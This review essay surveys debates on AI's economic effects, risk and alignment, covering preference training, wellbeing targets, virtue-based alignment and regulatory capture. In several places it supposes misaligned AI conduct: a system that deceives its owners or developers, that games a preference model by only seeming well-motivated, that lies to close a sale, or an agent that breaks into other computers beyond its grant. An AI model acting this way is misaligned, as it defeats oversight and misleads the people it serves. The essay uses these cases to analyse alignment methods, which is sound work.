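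The weakest part of the essay is its conclusion about risk. Ramani and Wang argue that bias and misuse are more pressing than existential risk, because an AI beyond human control would have to clear the same hurdles as an AI that transforms the economy. This does not follow, because one weak essential sector can hold back a whole economy, while an attacker needs only one method that works. An AI that helped terrorists make a biological weapon could kill millions of people without adding anything to GDP, and slow adoption by hospitals and planning offices would not prevent it. Such an attack would also be misuse, so misuse and existential risk overlap.

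The commenter, who also raised bioterrorism, accepted that an AI able to threaten humanity could probably also transform the economy. But the commenter argued that it would not have to do so first, so normal growth figures offer little reassurance. Wang has kept roughly the same priorities. In *AI's Reluctant Believer*, a later interview on the podcast *Dialectic*, he worries more about people misusing AI than about machines escaping control.

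### What AI can do now

The essay's technical predictions have held up less well than its economic arguments. Ramani and Wang wrote that another tenfold increase in computing power would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and quoted an analysis that called this impractical. The commenter on the Forum objected that the largest training runs then cost tens of millions. A table in the essay itself gave a cost of $28 billion for a run with about 600 times the estimated computation of GPT-4. Ramani and Wang explained that the higher figure assumed training would take three months instead of two years, and said that more computing power would not be enough without scientific breakthroughs anyway.

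The cost has not since stopped companies from scaling up. The Next Web describes a trillion-dollar build-out, though this pays for running AI systems as well as training them. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called self-improving AI a key part of the case for investing, and admitted that revenues "don't sustain" the spending. If investors lose patience, the cost may still stop companies from scaling up further.

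A possible shortage of good text had not stopped progress by 2026 either. Wang's *2024 letter* (2024) describes one way round the problem, which is to let a model use more computation while it works out an answer. He wrote that the results on tests of mathematics and programming "blew past my already bullish predictions". In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) reported measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the longest tasks that models complete about half the time. These grew from tasks that would take a skilled person four minutes, for GPT-4 in 2023, to tasks that would take about twelve hours, for the best model by spring 2026.

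AI also does a large part of the engineering in AI research. Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, noted that engineers increasingly have it write the tests and check the code too. Choosing what to study and judging the results seem harder for AI. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports on a trial that gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, though Ramani and Wang would expect this kind of failure.

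Epoch AI, a research group, has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. If the bottleneck theory is right, the lowest scores matter more than the average. In an assessment cited by the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind lists its thresholds for automating and for accelerating AI research as "not reached" by its Gemini 4 Argon model.

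Many insiders nevertheless expect this to change. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several colleagues to start a company that aims to eventually automate machine-learning research. Wang told *Dialectic* that he used to think AGI would not arrive in his lifetime, but now thinks it will.

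### What the economy shows

Businesses have adopted AI much faster than the essay's comparison with driverless trains suggests. According to figures from the corporate card company Ramp, cited in the notes to the January 2026 episode of The Gradient's podcast, 44% of US businesses pay for AI, up from 5% in early 2023. The average contract rose from $39,000 to $530,000. But buying a subscription is easier than reorganising a hospital, and the notes also mention "human inertia" and a consensus that the wider effects will come slowly.

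In a survey for Benaich's *State of AI Report*, 92% of respondents reported productivity gains. People who answer such a survey are probably keener on AI than most, and a worker who finishes a report faster does not necessarily help the company sell more. Ramani and Wang are concerned with output per person across the economy, which would have to grow by well over 3% a year for long enough to change the trend, since one good year could be a recovery from a bad one. No large economy is growing at close to Davidson's 30%, though his forecast runs to 2100.

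Employment is a less useful test of AI's effect on growth than it seems. In the economy of writers and builders, the share of workers who write falls from a half to about 1%, while output only doubles. Occupations exposed to AI could therefore lose many jobs even if a severe bottleneck elsewhere limits growth. High employment would not prove much either, because people might move to work that AI cannot do.

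Ramani and Wang also cited an estimate by OpenAI's economists that 19% of jobs had at least half of their tasks exposed to GPT-4, and stressed that more than 80% of jobs fell below that level. GPT-4 is now far behind newer models, so the estimate is of little use for judging the limits of AI in 2026. Wang's more durable argument, which he repeated to *Dialectic*, is that automating tasks does not automate the job, because the job shifts to the tasks that are left.

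The essay's last piece of evidence was the bond market. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. Either belief should reduce saving and raise long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation). A speaker on the Future of Life Institute's podcast notes that this makes interest rates more informative than share prices, because the two outcomes would move share prices in different directions. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish found that real rates over 10, 30 and 50 years were low, and concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

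This is good evidence of what investors believed in 2023, but weaker evidence of whether AI will speed up growth. Wang was working at one of the leading laboratories and still underestimated the next year's progress, so bond traders could easily have missed it too. Interest rates have also become harder to interpret, because companies are spending far more on data centres than their AI revenue can cover, and competition for funding can raise rates even if few lenders expect an economic transformation.

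## What AI alignment should aim at, and who decides

Like Ramani and Wang, Jessica Dai, a PhD student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Dai bases this view on what AI companies sell, and argues in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (October 2023) that much of what they call alignment is product development and is poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe. The essay appeared first in Reboot, which Dai cofounded, and then in The Gradient.

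### How preference training works

Dai starts from a definition by Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment team. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what a person wants it to do. This definition makes alignment look like an engineering problem, and the companies' main tool for it is preference training.

The developer begins with a language model that can answer questions but may also produce obscenities. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a judge picks the better one, meaning the more helpful, harmless and honest. The judges were people for ChatGPT and another AI for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answer a judge would pick. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the preference model rates highly. As Dai notes, the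 preference model is a substitute for asking all eight billion people about every possible answer.

In the usual version, the preference model gives each answer a score. If two answers score a and b, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Suppose 60% of judges prefer a blunt answer and 40% prefer a gentle one. The preference model will score the blunt answer about 0.4 higher, and a chatbot that only maximises its score will be blunt with everybody, including people who prefer a gentle answer. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

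### A good product, or a safe one?

Dai finds it "a bit too coincidental" that the main alignment methods are so good at improving products, and compares preference training to a focus group. Dai does not accuse the researchers of bad faith. But a company's objectives differ from those of its staff, and Anthropic used "helpful, harmless and honest" in its marketing.

The coincidence may be innocent, because any method that gets a system to do what people want will also make it easier to sell, just as good brakes help to sell cars. Dai's charge is stronger where making a system safer doesn't help to sell it. People comparing two answers may prefer a flattering one to an accurate one, and a company may spend its money on faults that customers notice and neglect those they would never see.

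Dai also asks whose values count. Training on a rough average of people's opinions is easier than handling disagreement, as the blunt chatbot shows. Christiano's definition has a further gap, because the person giving the orders may have bad intentions. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk that Matrice Jacobine shared online in 2025, the speaker takes this worry further and argues that the main danger of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would be the power it gives and the dangerous technologies it makes easier to build. An AI that always obeyed its owner would not remove that danger.

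The third charge is that preference training produces a chatbot that "sounds good" but leaves the underlying model largely unchanged. Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. They came up with Mei Ling and Mei Chen, who were both shy, studious and diligent, and chafed against their parents' expectations. One request to each chatbot is thin evidence. The stereotype was also visible in the text, so a judge could have marked it down.

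Dai's better argument is about the wording of Claude's principles. Under one of them, the judge had to say which answer "implies" that the AI wants only good for humanity. A judge who sees only the answer can reward only the appearance of good motives, so a deceptive system might score very well.

### Whether people have to hand over control

People who fear extinction from AI usually describe a system that grabs resources, exploits loopholes in its instructions or deceives its owners. Dai argues that all these scenarios require people to first let algorithms make consequential decisions or control things like the power grid. In Dai's view, constant talk of all-powerful AI makes this more likely because it makes AI seem fit for such decisions. Dai would rather start from what researchers and activists already know about algorithms in institutions. In criminal justice, for instance, an algorithm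 might reduce the number of people in jail without reducing racial disparities.

Dai acknowledges that many people who worry about extinction share the complaint about commercial incentives. They disagree more about delegation. In an online discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that a sufficiently capable AI would take over whether or not anyone trusted it, so one team's mistake could be enough for that to happen.

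That assumes an extraordinarily capable AI, but a weaker version of the objection still works. A company that lets an AI agent write software will probably give it internet access and permission to run programs. Nobody there would describe this as handing over a consequential decision. But if the agent can break into other computers, it can get things nobody decided to give it.

Competition is another problem for Dai's argument. If one bank lets an AI approve loans while its rival has staff check every application, the first bank will be faster and cheaper. The rival may have to copy it or lose customers, even if both would have preferred to keep people in charge. Davidson expected the same pressure to affect whole regions. So Dai may be right that society has a choice about delegating to AI, but a single company has little choice. Rules that bind all competitors would give companies more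 choice.

### Wellbeing as the aim

Joel Lehman, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, and Amanda Ngo, a coach and former product manager, proposed wellbeing as an alternative target to customers' preferences in *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* (August 2024). They complain that profit, research novelty and engagement currently steer AI development. On the podcast AXRP in 2025, Lehman gave the example of Replika, an app that offers AI companions. He said that if its makers optimise for market demand, they may end up with companions that make people feel good but don't help them connect with anyone else.

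Lehman and Ngo found the research on wellbeing confusing. Some theories equate wellbeing with pleasure, others with getting what one wants, and others with meeting psychological needs such as autonomy and competence. They decided that benefit must ultimately show up in people's lived experience. Most researchers agree on some ingredients, including close relationships, engaging work, a sense of growth and positive emotions. Lehman and Ngo add healthy institutions, because wellbeing over decades depends on schools, governments and markets.

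This definition is less neutral than they make it sound. Someone may want to know a painful truth even though it will make the rest of their life worse. If wellbeing means getting what one wants, an AI should tell them, but if it depends only on experience, perhaps it shouldn't. The theories agree about most ordinary cases, such as loneliness, so a developer could do a lot of good before having to choose between them.

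What Lehman and Ngo ask of developers is fairly concrete. To find out whether an AI respects autonomy, a developer would test four things:

- whether the model can work out what someone is trying to achieve and how skilled they are
- whether it asks useful questions instead of just handing over the answer
- whether people use it to automate work they actually find meaningful
- whether users report, in a proper psychological survey, that they feel more able to reach their goals

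Lehman and Ngo suggest adding biographies and supportive conversations to the training data, and having therapists or counsellors judge some of the answers. The preference model would then learn which answer is good for someone in the long run, as well as which one people like at the time. Developers can't wait decades to see how a user's life turns out, so they would need short-term stand-ins, such as the quality of the user's relationships. Lehman and Ngo also want companion apps that teach the social skills people need to make human friends, and published audits that would embarrass companies whose products do harm.

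The weak point is measurement. Lehman and Ngo want wellbeing benchmarks because AI developers compete to improve whatever benchmarks measure. But they also say nobody should optimise these measures directly, since an AI could "make us happy" by taking decisions away from us. It is hard to see how developers could compete on a benchmark without optimising for it. Lehman and Ngo recommend using many different measures and revising them often, which would help, but somebody still has to choose the measures and decide what to do when autonomy and happiness conflict.

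### Li's purposes and Grietzer's virtues

Kenneth Li, whose Othello experiment started the argument about world models, returned to The Gradient in September 2024 with *What's Missing From LLM Chatbots*. Li complains that preference training, at least in its original form, rewards one answer at a time, while a useful conversation has a purpose that runs through many answers. A good travel agent, for example, asks about the budget, suggests something, and finds out that one of the party hates flying, rather than demanding every detail at once.

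Li and several collaborators tested how well chatbots stick to a role. They gave two chatbots separate instructions and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round, the researchers asked a question in a separate branch of the conversation to test whether a chatbot was still following its instructions. Both models tested, LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, drifted from their instructions within about 1,600 tokens (short pieces of text), although some models could by then take in 100,000.

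As a remedy, Li and collaborators propose a small planning network. Before each reply, it reads the language model's internal summary of the conversation and adds a few artificial tokens to steer the reply. They trained the planner with rewards on simulated negotiations and other social tasks, where the steered model scored higher than GPT-4.

The drift result is now dated, because a model that stopped following its instructions after sixteen messages could hardly finish the twelve-hour tasks that Clark reported. Li's other point, that being pleasant and pursuing a purpose are different skills, holds up better.

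*After Orthogonality*, an essay by Peli Grietzer that The Gradient published in February 2026, long after its cutback, argues "that rational people don't have goals, and that rational AIs shouldn't have goals". Grietzer thinks people instead act from practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art. A practice, in this sense, is a network of actions, habits, standards and resources in which doing well now tends to lead to doing well later. The main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. A mathematician who cares about the subject therefore promotes it by doing it well, rather than by bribing or threatening people into accepting true theorems.

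Grietzer applies this to alignment, using the example of developers who want an AI to be transparent. If they make lifetime transparency its goal, it may deceive them today to stop them from making it less transparent tomorrow. If they give it a rule against lying, a capable AI may find ways around the rule. Grietzer would instead make transparency a virtue, something the AI promotes only by transparent means, and offers a rough formula for this. The value of an action is f(x) + g(y), where x is how transparent the action itself is and y is how much transparency the AI expects from its later actions. Both functions have an upper limit, and the limit on g is lower.

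Suppose f runs from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 3. If an honest answer scores 9 on f and a serious lie scores 2, no gain in future transparency can justify the lie, because g can make up at most 3 of the 7 points lost. The AI could still accept an answer that scores 8 on f if this raised g by 2.

Li and Grietzer mostly mean different things by a goal. Li means the task a conversation is for, such as planning a trip. Grietzer means an outcome that the agent values separately from how it achieves it. Grietzer's mathematician can spend a year trying to prove one theorem, and a chatbot could plan a trip helpfully and honestly without violating anything in *After Orthogonality*. Grietzer concedes in a footnote that one can describe such an agent as maximising an odd-looking utility function.

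Li and Grietzer do conflict over training. Li suggests learning from signs of success in real use, such as whether a customer buys the product from an AI salesman. If the purchase is all that counts, training will reward a lie that closes the sale, which Grietzer wants to prevent. Training on purchases alone would also be the clearest case of Dai's complaint, since the training signal would be revenue. Li recognises that others could misuse the planner and recommends more research on attacks that unfold over several rounds.

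Under Grietzer's own proposal, an AI devoted to mathematics might decide that turning the Earth into computers counts as doing mathematics. Grietzer thinks practices have natural boundaries that could exclude this, but admits that the question is complicated, and relies on general virtues such as kindness to keep one practice from damaging others. These virtues also have to survive competition. Grietzer's example is an engineering manager who can always find ways to become more effective without becoming less nice. Even if that is true, a ruthless rival could become more effective sooner.

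A reader of the newsletter version, *the reasonable effectiveness of virtue*, liked the idea of pursuing a thing in its own spirit but doubted that this kind of rationality comes naturally to AIs. Another essay, *Aligning to Virtues*, favours virtues as a target but concedes that they leave an AI more leeway, which makes it harder to tell whether the training worked.

Dai's objection also applies to the training plan. Grietzer would have a scoring model, probably a language model, rate how kind or honest each action is. This is close to a preference model, and it may also reward actions that only look kind. Grietzer suggests using the trained AI to build a better scoring model, with human experts checking that it is better. But if the first AI learned only to look kind, the experts would need some way to detect that.

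### Fair agreement among people who disagree

None of these essays settles who chooses the purposes, virtues or measures of wellbeing. Iason Gabriel, the Google DeepMind philosopher whom Bashir interviewed in November 2025, has worked on that question for years. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguished between aligning AI with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values.

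A person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, considered preferences, interests and values can all differ. Someone might instruct an app to keep playing episodes of a series but intend to stop at bedtime. Their past behaviour reveals a preference for watching until three in the morning, though on reflection they would prefer to sleep, which is also in their interest. Values bring in other people, such as a neighbour who can hear the show through a thin wall. Dai's account of preference training puts it closest to revealed preferences. These are the preferences of the judges, who may be nothing like the user.

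Gabriel looks for principles that people with different values could all accept as fair. He and Bashir discussed the philosopher John Rawls, who called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. For example, a believer and an atheist may both support freedom of worship for different reasons. Gabriel and Bashir also discussed Rawls's problem of stability, which is whether people would keep supporting the principles once they had to live under them.

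In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling propose that AI alignment should aim to treat everyone's claims fairly. They consider "follow the user's intentions" and "be helpful, honest and harmless" incomplete because neither gives an AI enough guidance when its work affects several parties. If a landlord uses an AI to deal with tenants, for example, helping one side may harm the other.

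A decision can be fair without following the majority. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's work, argues for respecting claims in proportion to their strength and for some randomness in automated decisions. If two people need the same flat and one has a somewhat stronger claim, a weighted lottery still gives the other a real chance. If many landlords instead use the same system and it always picks the higher score, the same person may lose every time.

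Gabriel's answer to "whose values?" is better than averaging paid judges' opinions, but someone still needs the authority to run the procedure and make companies follow the result. Otherwise, a company can hold an excellent public consultation and then ignore it.

### Whether alignment training goes deeper than manners

Li's essay gives some support to Dai's charge of superficiality. Preference training uses far less data than a model's original training, and it usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to what it was before. Li calls a chatbot's persona "merely a thin added layer" on a system that basically writes fluent English.

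The drift experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because it tested whether chatbots kept to written instructions, not how far preference training had changed them. Drift can still be dangerous, since a chatbot that drifts from its safety instructions becomes easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

A better test would put a model in situations unlike any a judge had rated, give it something to gain by deceiving people, and check its actions as well as its statements. If it behaved well only in cases that resembled its training, Dai would be right.

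Dai's complaint that the training doesn't change what a model can do matters less. As Lehman and Ngo note, many models refuse to explain how to build a bomb even though they could. A surgeon also knows how to kill a patient, but the patient is safe because the surgeon reliably won't. The hard part with a chatbot is finding out how reliably it refuses.

### Who writes the rules

Dai accused OpenAI of lobbying for weaker regulation while publicly asking for government involvement. Dai also warned that letting the leading companies help design the law was a clear path to regulatory capture, in which rules serve the industry they should restrain.

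Capture can be hard to recognise because the same rule may protect both the public and the largest companies. For example, a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing of advanced models could make people safer, but a large company could pay for them more easily than a small one.

The law's effect on start-ups would depend largely on where it set its threshold. If it covered only the few companies training the strongest models, it would barely affect start-ups until they became serious competitors, which is also when the incumbents would most want to slow them down.

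Such a law could be a good idea despite Dai's warning, because legislators could adopt measures that the companies favour and still let people outside the industry set the threshold and choose the evaluators. Dai's point about lobbying is a reason to compare what a company says in public with the changes it asks legislators to make, since a public statement requires very little of the company.

Even a law free of regulatory capture could leave much of Dai's question unanswered. If the law covered only models too dangerous to train or use, a company could obey it and still decide for itself whether its chatbot should be blunt or gentle, what counts as harm, and whether to tell a lonely user to log off and call a friend.
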